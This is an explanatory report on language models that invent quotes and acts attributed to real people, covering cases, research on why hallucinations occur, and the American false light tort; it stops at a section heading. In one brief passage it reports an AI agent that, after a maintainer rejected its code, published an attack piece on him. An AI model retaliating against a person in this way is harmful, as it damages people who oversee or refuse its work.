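# False Light and the Invention of Quotes and Acts by Language Models

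## Kinds of invented quotes and invented acts

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes attribute words to real people who never said them, or acts to people who never did them. In the past few years, such inventions have appeared in court filings, newspapers, a government report and at least one book, and some of the people concerned have sued. These inventions seem to fit false light, an American tort (a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue) that protects people against highly offensive false portrayals even where they cannot prove that their reputation suffered. Courts developed it with publishers and broadcasters in mind, and whether it can also guide what a model should write about people is an open question.

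### What a model does when someone asks about a person

A language model writes one word at a time, computing which words are likely to follow the question and the text it has written so far. The likelihoods come from training on an enormous body of text. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) explain in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that a model asked about Richard Nixon's crimes will probably answer correctly, because its training text covers Nixon thoroughly. If asked about someone who seldom appears in that text, the model may produce a "best guess" in the same assured prose.

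In one such guess, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely claimed that Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley had written academic articles about trade secrets, and Henderson and colleagues suspect that the model linked the name to the subject and the subject to the offence. That model is long out of date, and even in 2023 its successor did not repeat the claim. Their observation that the false stories read just like the true ones has lasted better. The false stories even included made-up quotations from made-up articles attributed to reputable newspapers.

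Many chatbots now search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, which helps but doesn't prevent all false attributions. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. According to the full report, 1,053 of the answers contained a direct quote, and 12% of those had a significant problem with it. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the percentage describes older models, but the individual errors still show the different ways an attribution can go wrong.

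In this report, a *fabrication* is a statement or act that a model attributes to a real person without any basis in fact, whether by error or because a user asked for it. A *hallucination* is a fabrication or other falsehood, such as a wrong date for a battle, that a model produces by error and presents as fact. A comic speech that a user requests for a president is therefore a fabrication but not a hallucination.

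*Abstention* is when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. The assistants rarely abstained in the broadcasters' test, refusing 17 of 3,113 questions. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right about nine times in ten when it is 90% confident. BBC-EBU reports an example of poor calibration from Gemini. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that they had been and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station on a trip planned for eight days.

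*Grounding* means tying a model's statement to a source text that a reader can check. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which this was missing. A journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise expert quotes from an earlier article, but the article was never entered into the tool. The tool produced quotes anyway, and Berlingske printed them.

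### Invented quotes

Mark Sableman is a media lawyer and a partner at the American firm Thompson Coburn. *AI Hallucinated Me. If You Are a Writer, It May Hallucinate You* (Sableman, January 2026) describes an automatic alert Sableman received about an article on a celebrity libel case. The article introduced Sableman as a nationally recognized media attorney and quoted a statement about libel law that Sableman had never made. The statement also misdescribed which facts a publisher has to check further after a journalistic investigation, an error that would embarrass any libel lawyer.

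The title of a piece that Sableman had supposedly written appeared beneath the quote, underlined and in light blue like a link, but the page's code contained no link. The article's author was called George Daniel in the byline and Richard in the biography. Sableman concluded from all this, and from the amount of advertising on the page, that someone had used an AI program to produce clickbait. Nobody has admitted this, but the inference is fairly safe.

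The site later attributed a second invented quote to Sableman, this one closer to what he had written. It at first refused to remove that quote, but did so when Sableman's firm invoked British data protection law. The rest of the article stayed online.

In February 2026, Ars Technica, a well-regarded technology news site, retracted an article containing invented quotes. The article concerned Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library. Shambaugh had rejected code submitted by an AI agent (a program that acts online by itself), and the agent had responded by publishing an attack on Shambaugh. The article attributed quotes to Shambaugh's blog that did not appear there. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) confirmed that an AI tool had generated them, and the site fired the reporter, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated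 Quotes*.

Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that a reporter asked a chatbot for quotes from the blog and that the chatbot, unable to read it, generated plausible ones.

The consulting firm Deloitte did the same in Australia, in a report for which it charged the government A$440,000. The report attributed a made-up quote to a federal court judgment and cited academic papers that did not exist. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, pointed out the errors. Newsday (2025) reported that Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 and agreed to refund part of the fee.

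Careful editing does not reliably catch invented quotes. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, says that the book went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes but still came out with 26 quotes that did not hold up, including one attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher. The editors had caught the dead links and false reference numbers but missed errors that read well.

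### Invented acts and mistaken identity

Some invented acts are as serious as the trade secrets judgment against Lemley, but others look harmless. In 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that credited the novelists Isabel Allende and Min Jin Lee with books that neither had written. A freelance writer had compiled the list with Claude, according to The Straits Times' *High-profile gaffes surrounding AI use offer cautionary tale, in Singapore and beyond* (2026). Writing a novel is not shameful, and it is hard to see what either author lost.

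*Conflation* attaches true facts about one person to another, usually one with a similar name. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, says that Google's AI Overview (the summary above its search results) listed MacIsaac as being on the national sex offender registry and having convictions for sexual assault and for luring a child online. MacIsaac traces the mistake to articles about another man from Atlantic Canada with the same surname. A First Nation in Nova Scotia saw the summary in December 2025, cancelled a MacIsaac concert and later apologised. MacIsaac is suing Google for $1.5 million. No court had tested the claims when the Canadian radio station CKOM carried the story in May 2026.

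A model can misattribute real quotes in the same way. Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister, called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but ChatGPT attributed the remark to President Zelensky. The article ChatGPT cited named the right speaker.

### Altered quotes and false sources

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the broadcasters' study, distinguishes quotes that a model makes up completely from those that only partly match what the person said. Sharon Graham, leader of the British trade union Unite, had complained of "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". Perplexity's version had "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation". Most readers would get about the same idea of Graham's position from either version, but Perplexity's loses her anger, and compensation is arguably a different demand from mitigation.

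The border between the two kinds is not always clear. In spring 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, as calling on "turncoats" in parliament to resign and stand for election again. Its correction, which Tobitt reproduces, describes the remark as an AI summary of Poilievre's views that the tool had presented as a quotation. Poilievre never used the word "turncoats", and in the speech that the newspaper now quotes, he instead proposed letting constituents petition to remove members who switch parties. The remark was inaccurate even as a summary, because it reflected his general hostility to defectors but not his wording or his proposed remedy.

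A language model can attach a false source to a true claim as easily as to a false one. ChatGPT cited an article by Janne Toivonen, a reporter at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, for several statements about Viktor Orbán, including that he had weakened judicial independence. That statement is not in Toivonen's article, whether or not it is true. If the source does not exist, the citation is also an invented act, because it credits a named person with writing something. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes a journal editor who retracted an article with hallucinated citations and then wrote to all six scholars whose names it had misused. Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard and one of the six, suspects that most such citations are never discovered.

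### Inventions that someone asks for

In a *requested invention*, a user asks the model to make up words or acts for a real person, as in satire, fiction or propaganda. Esquire Singapore had photographs of the actor Mackenyu for its March 2026 issue but no interview, so its staff gave Claude and Copilot his earlier interviews and had them generate answers to new questions. The magazine told its readers this, but they were still angry, particularly about the answers concerning Mackenyu's late father, which Esquire later removed. PC Gamer's *Magazine generates fake AI interview with One Piece actor Mackenyu* quotes a journalist who objected that, apart from the disclaimers, the piece looked like any other interview.

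The Straits Times reports that the owner of a car-detailing business in Singapore used ChatGPT, without any disclosure, to write five-star reviews in the names of eight real customers. The scheme was exposed when one of them found a review that she had not written. In both cases, the model produced what the user wanted, so it had not malfunctioned, at least in the technical sense.

### Three harms

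MacIsaac's case contains every harm that matters here. The most familiar is lost reputation. People thought worse of MacIsaac, and organisers cancelled a concert. MacIsaac was also distressed, and told the Canadian Press of feeling afraid on stage a few days later because of what the audience might have read. The summary harmed the concert's organisers too, by misleading them into a decision they regretted when they had no particular reason to doubt it.

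In other cases the three do not occur together. Readers of the Chicago list looked for books that did not exist, while Allende's reputation was presumably unharmed. Deloitte's client paid for a legal quotation it could not use. The Mackenyu interview is nearly the reverse. Anyone who read the disclaimer knew that the answers were artificial, so the main remaining complaint is on behalf of the actor, who found a machine's words about a dead parent printed under his name.

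Shambaugh's case is perhaps the most instructive, because the invented quotes were not discreditable. One warned that AI agents can research people and publish stories about them at scale, which is close to what Shambaugh thinks, but Shambaugh still asked for a correction. Sableman likewise fought to remove the second quote, which resembled Sableman's own writings. Both seem to be defending an interest in choosing their own words. A person can have that interest without losing clients or sleep over an invented quote. It is closer to distress at being misrepresented than to lost reputation, though neither label fits it exactly.

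In American law, an invented quote or act can fall under two torts, defamation and false light. Defamation covers false statements of fact that injure a person's reputation, and the statement need only reach one person other than its subject. False light is a privacy tort that covers publicizing a highly offensive false portrayal of a person with the required fault. The person portrayed need not prove injury to reputation, but the portrayal must reach the public at large, and one made in a single user's conversation with a chatbot ordinarily does not.

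A developer could base a model's conduct on preventing damage to reputation, deception of readers, or distress to the person portrayed. A rule about reputation would give little reason to object to flattering inventions or to the quotes that Ars Technica printed. A rule about deception would cover both, but it would treat a false quote much like a wrong date, and it would permit any cruelty that was clearly labelled as invented. A rule about distress would focus on the person portrayed, but it might rule out satire, which is often meant to upset its target. False light is mostly about distress, but it also requires the portrayal to be false and highly offensive, and those two conditions might make it usable as a rule for models.

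## How a language model comes to invent facts about a person

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns the patterns in an enormous body of text and becomes a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. In *post-training*, developers turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions and, ideally, indicates when it cannot. Base models tend to fill gaps with plausible inventions, and post-training has so far only partly removed this tendency.

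### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proves that a base model will get some facts wrong even if its training text contains no errors. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. A model can learn to add numbers it has never seen together because arithmetic follows rules, but it can't work out from any rule that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, to use the paper's example. Most of what people do is arbitrary in this sense, including most of what a model might falsely accuse them of.

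The proof relies on the *singleton rate*, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of examples. Suppose the text contains ten sentences that give someone's birthday. Six give Albert Einstein's, two give Marie Curie's, and the other two come from the obituaries of two different people who are mentioned nowhere else. Two of the ten examples are singletons, so the singleton rate is 20%.

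The singleton rate is also roughly the chance that the next example will be something new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Ten sentences are far too few for a good estimate, but the principle is the same with millions. If a fifth of the examples are birthdays that came up only once, about a fifth of the birthdays in new text of the same sort will belong to people the model has never encountered. A base model imitates its training text, where a sentence about someone's birthday usually gives a date, so it gives a date for these people too. With no pattern to go by, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear only once.

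Kalai and colleagues base their formal proof on a simpler task, sorting statements into true and false. Any model that generates statements can also sort them, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. The proof shows that a model's error rate when generating statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting equal numbers of true and false ones. If the statements are about birthdays the model has never seen, it can only guess when sorting them and is wrong half the time, so it is wrong nearly always when generating them.

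The exact bound subtracts a few corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the singleton rate, W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions allows, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays W is 364, so 2/W takes off about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples, the term containing N takes off another 1.5 points, and a perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 20% must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples the same term grows to almost 12 points, and the guaranteed error rate falls below 8%. The rate need not be much higher than s, either. The same theorem shows that some training method would keep a calibrated model's errors to about 20.1% in the case with 100 million examples.

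The theorem assumes that the facts are random and independent of one another, that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher in real conditions, which don't fully match these assumptions.

The bound's most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. Here that means only that statements the model gives more than a certain probability make up the same share of its output as of real text. Pretraining pushes a model towards this, but post-training need not preserve it, so the bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues think chatbots keep guessing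 partly because most tests used to compare them give no credit for saying they don't know.

The bound also fails to cover some of the inventions that matter most to the people concerned. A yes-or-no question, such as whether someone has ever been convicted of a crime, has only one wrong answer, so 2/W equals 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. The 2025 paper covers such questions with separate theorems. The bound doesn't explain invented titles of books and articles either. Kalai and Vempala point out that even an uncited paper usually appears on its author's CV and in several indexes, so few titles are singletons and pretraining creates no statistical reason to invent them. The imaginary novels in the Chicago Sun-Times and the imaginary papers in Deloitte's report need another explanation, perhaps that a model has limited room to store titles.

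### Why little-known people are most exposed

Einstein's birthday appears often in the training text, and large models seldom get it wrong. Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, is well known in computer science but not outside it. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, in July, June and January, but the correct date is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and DeepSeek wrongly attributed the degree to Harvard.

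Models are also better at attributing quotations to famous people. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, gave eleven models thousands of quotations and asked who had written each one. Accuracy rose steadily with the author's fame, which they estimated from the number of Google results for the name. Among equally famous authors, the models were most accurate for white authors, particularly white men.

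A model may be more likely to invent facts about a little-known person than about someone who never appears in its training text. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers to questions about real but obscure things, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries, with their answers to questions about made-up artworks and papers. The models invented more answers about the real things and declined to answer more often about the fictitious ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a made-up title does not appear in the training text, while an obscure real one appears just enough to encourage a guess. They call this middle level of familiarity a "dangerous middle zone". Lemley, Sableman and Shambaugh are roughly in this position, since each has published enough for a model to connect the name with a subject.

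### Familiar names with missing facts

Research on the inner workings of models suggests why a little coverage of a person can be worse than none. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic has long since replaced. The researchers looked for *features*, patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of "can't answer" features is on by default and leads Haiku to reply that it has too little information. Other features respond to familiar names and switch the "can't answer" features off.

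Haiku answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about Michael Batkin, a name it did not recognise. When Anthropic's researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku replied, quite consistently, that he plays chess. Anthropic found that the model can also invent an answer without this intervention if it recognises a name but has no other information about the person, because recognising the name switches off the refusal.

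For example, Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. The guess was reasonable because Karpathy works in that field. The known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Henderson and colleagues suspected something very similar in Lemley's case.

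The explanation is incomplete. The researchers had to push the features far beyond their normal levels to get these effects, and activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan.

Other models have similar features. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found them in Google's Gemma 2 (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They counted a player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then looked for features active almost exclusively for one group. The feature for unknown names responded even to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan".

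Ferrando and colleagues tested the features on 100 questions about unknown subjects. The smaller version of Gemma 2 normally refused some of these. Turning up the "unknown" feature made it refuse nearly all of them, and removing the feature made it refuse far fewer. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1. The researchers had found these features in the base model, so post-training apparently connected an existing mechanism for recognising names to refusal.

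A language model may answer questions about a person even when its internal activity marks the name as unfamiliar. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined 2,520 answers from Bielik, a family of Polish language models, about athletes, 42 of whom did not exist. Only two answers were refusals and one was hedged, although the models' internal activity distinguished familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly. Familiarity was also a poor guide to accuracy, because the models, especially the smallest, invented details about athletes they did recognise.

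Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small Chinese model. It refused 147, all of them about events after its training text ended. It refused none of the questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two thirds of those wrong. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony, for example, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the actual winner. Unlike Haiku, this model seems to answer by default and to refuse only when given a cue, such as a recent date. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Whether a model answers or refuses by default probably depends on post-training choices like these.

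Kazei also pushed Qwen's internal activity towards refusal. Most of the wrong answers then began like refusals, but only about a third became actual refusals, and the rest reverted to giving an answer. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into inventions but left correct answers intact. The mechanism therefore seems to control how a reply begins, separately from the facts the model has stored.

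Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models from five families. Just before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's score for the most likely word to begin an answer with its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention. On questions that had no answer, the scores favoured answering in 27% of cases on average, ranging from 11% to 41%. The scores nevertheless distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions far better than chance, so the models contained some information about whether a question could be answered. The parts of a model that favour answering act early in the computation, while those that favour abstaining act later and are often too weak to overcome them.

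Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the kind of fact. For some kinds, a single formula can turn the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. *Relational Linearity Is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that four models were more likely to invent an answer about an unknown subject, rather than refuse, when such a formula fitted well. Such a formula gives a plausible result for any name, even one the model has no information about.

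Most of the recent studies used small models whose internal workings outside researchers can examine. It is uncertain whether the largest commercial models work the same way.

### People who share a name

A language model can conflate people who share a name even when it isn't missing any facts about them. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) tested this by having models write biographies for 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, with an average of 4.6 entries per name. The biographies combined true statements about different people into a false account of one person. Someone who checked such a biography sentence by sentence could find support for everything in it.

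The experiments on Gemma suggest how this happens. Ferrando and colleagues found that early parts of the model gather the pieces of a name at its last word, and that later parts use the result to retrieve facts. When two people have the same name, the model presumably starts that retrieval from almost the same point for both, unless something else in the text tells them apart. MacIsaac shared only a surname with the other man, and the summary came from a search engine, so the system may instead have confused them while reading articles about the other man.

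The nearest evidence does not support the idea that models always favor the more famous person in such a mix-up. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports on questions that made models choose between two scientists. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of the questions but in only 45% to 57% of the errors, depending on the model. These scientists did not share a name, though, so the result may not apply to mix-ups between people who do.

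### Leading questions and snowballing

The wording of a question can also lead a model to invent facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". It has no true continuation, but writers rarely start such a sentence and then admit they don't know the names, so a base model will supply some. Similarly, "What was Jane Doe convicted of?" presupposes a conviction, and in ordinary text the reply is likely to name an offence. It also replaces the yes-or-no question of whether she was convicted with an open one that has many wrong answers.

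Developers try to train chatbots to challenge false premises, but Nguyen and colleagues cite large evaluations in which even leading models did not do this reliably. Nobody seems to have systematically tested chatbots with false accusations against named people, which matter most for false light.

Once a model has accepted a false premise or made a mistake, it may invent further claims to support the error. Zhang, Press and colleagues called this *snowballing* in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked GPT-4 whether any senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania. GPT-4 answered yes and named John P. Hale. In a separate conversation, it correctly said that Hale had attended Bowdoin.

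GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before writing any explanation. After a wrong "yes", the model named a senator to support that answer. When Zhang and colleagues presented the false supporting claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as wrong and ChatGPT 67%. Telling the models to reason before answering eliminated the errors about senators, but not those on two other sets of questions. Both models are now obsolete, and many of their successors reason before they answer.

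Models still repeat some of their mistakes in longer conversations. Fan and colleagues held three-turn conversations with models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in the first reply reappeared later. A chatbot normally processes the whole conversation before each reply, so its earlier mistakes become part of its input. A false accusation could persist in the same way. The researchers did not test whether a model would correct its mistake if the user challenged it.

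### Misread web pages

Web search should help with all of this because the model no longer has to rely on what it retained from training. Kalai and Vempala also note that there is no clear statistical reason for a model to misstate a document it has been given, since it could check its answer against the text.

Models misstate documents even when they can look them up. Fan and colleagues asked models for answers with citations and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. On research questions, web search cut the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 39% to 7%. But the cited source still failed to support the claim in 30% of cases for Opus 4.5 and 52% for GPT-5.2. The questions were deliberately hard, so everyday rates are probably lower.

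The models invented details partly because many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which they could not open from the search results. They could find only the title and perhaps a summary. This resembles what Shambaugh thinks happened with the blog that blocked AI programs.

The Svyrydenko quote needs a different explanation, because the article that ChatGPT cited named the right speaker. Perhaps ChatGPT's training text linked Ukrainian policy with Zelensky so strongly that the model produced his name instead of the minister's, but nobody has traced the error.

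### Why invented quotes look authentic

Some of the false quotes that models produce originated with people. In an experiment in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), a model attributed "Only the dead have seen the end of war" to Plato and "I cannot tell a lie" to George Washington. People have repeated both misattributions for generations, and the model presumably learned them from its training text. The quotes in the Ars Technica article cannot have come from training text, because nobody had written them before.

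Quotes in journalism follow a formula: quotation marks, a sentence or two of opinion in a slightly conversational tone, and the speaker's name and job. This pattern appears so often in training data that a model can reproduce it. Human writers use quotation marks to tell readers that the words are someone else's. A language model generates the marks like any other character, and unless its developers have added a separate check, nothing compares the quoted words with a source. The same is true of citations, such as the imitation link under Sableman's invented quote.

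The parts of a quote that readers can easily check are also the parts a model is most likely to get right. Fan and colleagues suggest that models handle the titles of papers better than their contents because titles appear all over the web, while the details usually appear only in the paper. A public figure's name, job and general opinions also appear on many pages, but the exact words of a remark may exist on only one. Models are also bad at matching words with speakers. In tests by Berman and colleagues, with no web search and with reasoning switched off, even GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet named the right author only about a quarter of the time.

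An exact quote is thus a little like the birthday in an obituary, except that it has far more than 364 wrong versions and people's words are not random. Anyone who has read about Shambaugh's dispute could guess that he would warn about AI agents publishing stories about people. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) names the tools in that case as ChatGPT and an experimental program based on Claude Code. Either could have had enough information about the dispute to write something Shambaugh might well have said. His predictable opinions made the quotes convincing, but they were not enough to work out his actual words.

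## The false light tort, element by element

Most American tort law is state law that judges have developed case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and law professors, summarizes it in volumes called Restatements. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it, but many state courts have taken their definition of false light from section 652E of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977).

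Section 652E applies to someone who gives publicity to a matter about another person that places that person before the public in a false light. The publisher is liable for invasion of privacy if the false light "would be highly offensive to a reasonable person" and the publisher knew that the material was false and misleading, or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

False light is part of privacy law for historical reasons, even though a false story reveals no secret. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a right to privacy in an 1890 article, and over the next seventy years American courts used the phrase for very different complaints. In 1960 the torts scholar William Prosser sorted the cases into four groups: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicising private facts, placing someone in a false light, and using someone's name or likeness for one's own benefit. Prosser later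 wrote that the four had "almost nothing in common" beyond interfering with a person's right to be let alone. The Tennessee Supreme Court quoted that passage in *West v. Media General Convergence* (2001). Despite these differences, the American Law Institute adopted all four categories.

### Publicity

The Digital Media Law Project's *False Light*, a legal guide for online publishers, notes that false light, unlike defamation, requires wide publication. The Institute's commentary defines this as communication to the public at large, or to so many people that the matter is substantially certain to become public knowledge. A story in even a small newspaper meets this standard, but a letter to someone's employer normally does not, however much damage it does.

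Some courts, notably in Illinois, have accepted disclosure to a few people with whom the plaintiff has a special relationship, such as colleagues or neighbours, as sufficient publicity. Others follow the Institute's rule.

The facts of the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Salve Chipola, III v. Sean Flannery* (2025) would have tested that rule. At a high school basketball game in January 2020, Sean Flannery told a school official that Salve Chipola was a drug dealer who supplied students. The school banned Chipola from its grounds. Chipola sued for false light, claiming that this reputation had spread throughout the county. Flannery had apparently spoken to only one official, so the claim looks weak on publicity, but the court didn't reach that question because Chipola had sued too late.

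### Identification of the plaintiff

The false matter has to concern the plaintiff, and readers have to be able to tell that it does. The plaintiff is usually named, but a description or photograph can also be enough. A remark about a large group normally doesn't identify anyone in it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Time, Inc. v. Hill* (1967) shows how a publisher can present someone else's fiction as a real family's experience. In September 1952 three escaped convicts held James Hill, his wife and their five children hostage for 19 hours in their home outside Philadelphia. Hill told reporters afterwards that the convicts had been courteous and nonviolent. The family moved to Connecticut and turned down further publicity.

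Joseph Hayes then wrote *The Desperate Hours*, a novel and later a play about escaped convicts who take a family hostage, beat the father and son, and subject the daughter to a sexual insult. Hayes had collected clippings about several such incidents. He testified that the Hills' ordeal had "triggered" the writing, but that he had not consciously portrayed them.

In February 1955 Life magazine reported that the play re-enacted what had happened to the Hills, and illustrated the article with photographs of the actors in the Hills' former house. An early draft had named the family only in a caption, but a copy editor moved the name into the first sentence. Hill's complaint was about the article because it presented the beatings and the insult to the public as part of his family's history.

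### Falsity

Material can satisfy this element even if every sentence in it is true. In New Jersey, it must be false or at least capable of giving the public a false impression of the plaintiff, so a misleading arrangement of true facts may be enough. Small mistakes do not satisfy the element.

*The Warren Spahn Story*, Milton Shapiro's children's biography of a famous baseball pitcher, contained far more than small mistakes. Shapiro invented dialogue, rearranged the chronology and made up incidents from Spahn's childhood, marriage and military service. He credited Spahn with a Bronze Star, a military decoration Spahn had never claimed, even after the Army replied that Spahn had not earned one in combat, though it added that its records were not absolutely accurate.

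In *Spahn v. Julian Messner, Inc.* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals distinguished a fictitious biography from an accurate one with minor errors. As a public figure, Spahn could not have stopped a factual account of his career, but he could stop a fictitious one presented as his biography. The trial court had awarded him $10,000 and an injunction against the book, and the Court of Appeals upheld both.

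Spahn and Hill both sued under a 1903 New York statute that forbids using a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The state's courts had extended it to fictionalised accounts presented as fact. Their claims therefore closely resembled false light, but the courts were not applying section 652E, which the Institute had not yet published.

### When an altered quotation is false

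Falsity is harder to define for quotations, because even honest journalists drop repetitions, repair grammar and reconstruct sentences from notes. The leading decision on when such changes make a quotation false is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), a defamation case.

Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had lost his job at the Sigmund Freud Archives after turning against Freud's theories. Janet Malcolm interviewed him for The New Yorker and wrote a profile whose long quotations made him look vain and reckless. Masson sued over six passages that did not appear in that form in more than 40 hours of tape. Malcolm replied that she had not taped some conversations but had typed up notes of them. Because the court was deciding whether the case could go to a jury, it assumed that Masson was right about what he had said.

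Masson proposed that any knowing change beyond grammar or syntax should count as a knowing falsehood. The court rejected this as unworkable. It also rejected the appeals court's much looser test, which protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of what the speaker had said. Readers take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own, but the looser test would have let a journalist present an interpretation as a quotation without fear of liability.

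The test the court chose was whether the alteration causes "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". Its comparison of the passages with the tapes gives a good idea of what that means:

| Malcolm's version | On the tape | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| Masson's seniors treated him like an "intellectual gigolo" | They thought him too junior to be seen with | A jury could find a material change, since the phrase suggests trading integrity for gain |
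| He would have made Freud's house a place of "sex, women, fun" | He praised the library, and elsewhere talked of great parties there | A closer question, but one for a jury |
| He changed his middle name because "it sounded better" | He "just liked" the name, and it was a return to his roots | No material change |
| He did not know why he had added a remark about the sterility of psychoanalysis | He added it because he believed it was true | Material change |
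| Analysts would call him the greatest analyst after Freud | He predicted that no analyst would support his book | Material change, because nothing on the tape had the same arrogant tone |
| Asked to keep silent because it was "the honorable thing", he replied that they "had the wrong man" | The request also held out hopes of saving face and getting his job back | Material change |

The last passage best shows that leaving words out can misquote someone, since that was Malcolm's main change there. Masson had refused an offer that appealed partly to his self-interest, and the cut made him appear to refuse an appeal to honour. The passage about the greatest analyst mixed a line that Masson really had spoken, that analysis "stands or falls with me now", with others that nobody could find.

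The court reasoned that a false quotation can injure someone in two ways. It can convey a false fact about the speaker, as when an official appears to confess to a crime. It can also make the speaker look bad for having said it, whether or not the content is true. Boasting that he was the greatest analyst who ever lived would make Masson look bad even if the boast were true. A quotation can be more damaging than a critic's description because readers assume that people don't criticize themselves without cause.

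The court also recognized that no reasonable reader would take some quotations literally. A reviewer may write an obviously hypothetical conversation, and an author may warn that a work is historical fiction or that its dialogue comes from memory. Malcolm's profile contained no such warning, and it appeared in a magazine known for checking its facts.

Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, thought the majority had made a simple question complicated. In his view, a reporter who attributes words to someone, knowing that the person did not say them, has written a knowing falsehood, and whether it does any harm is a separate question. White imagined Malcolm inventing a remark by Masson that he wore contact lenses, which would be a deliberate falsehood but which no court would call libel. White's approach has the advantage of separating the falsehood from the injury. The majority's approach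 puts more weight on meaning, which is probably a better guide to what most people object to, but it leaves speakers with no claim over invented quotes that match their views.

Masson eventually lost. *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, reports that the jury in a second trial found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find the recklessness that libel required.

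*Masson* was a libel case, so a change in meaning counted only if it could hurt a reputation. A court borrowing the test for false light would presumably ask instead whether the change made the portrayal highly offensive. It would still compare the quotation with the person's actual words, and if the quotation had no original, it could compare it with whatever the person is known to have said on the subject.

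### Highly offensive to a reasonable person

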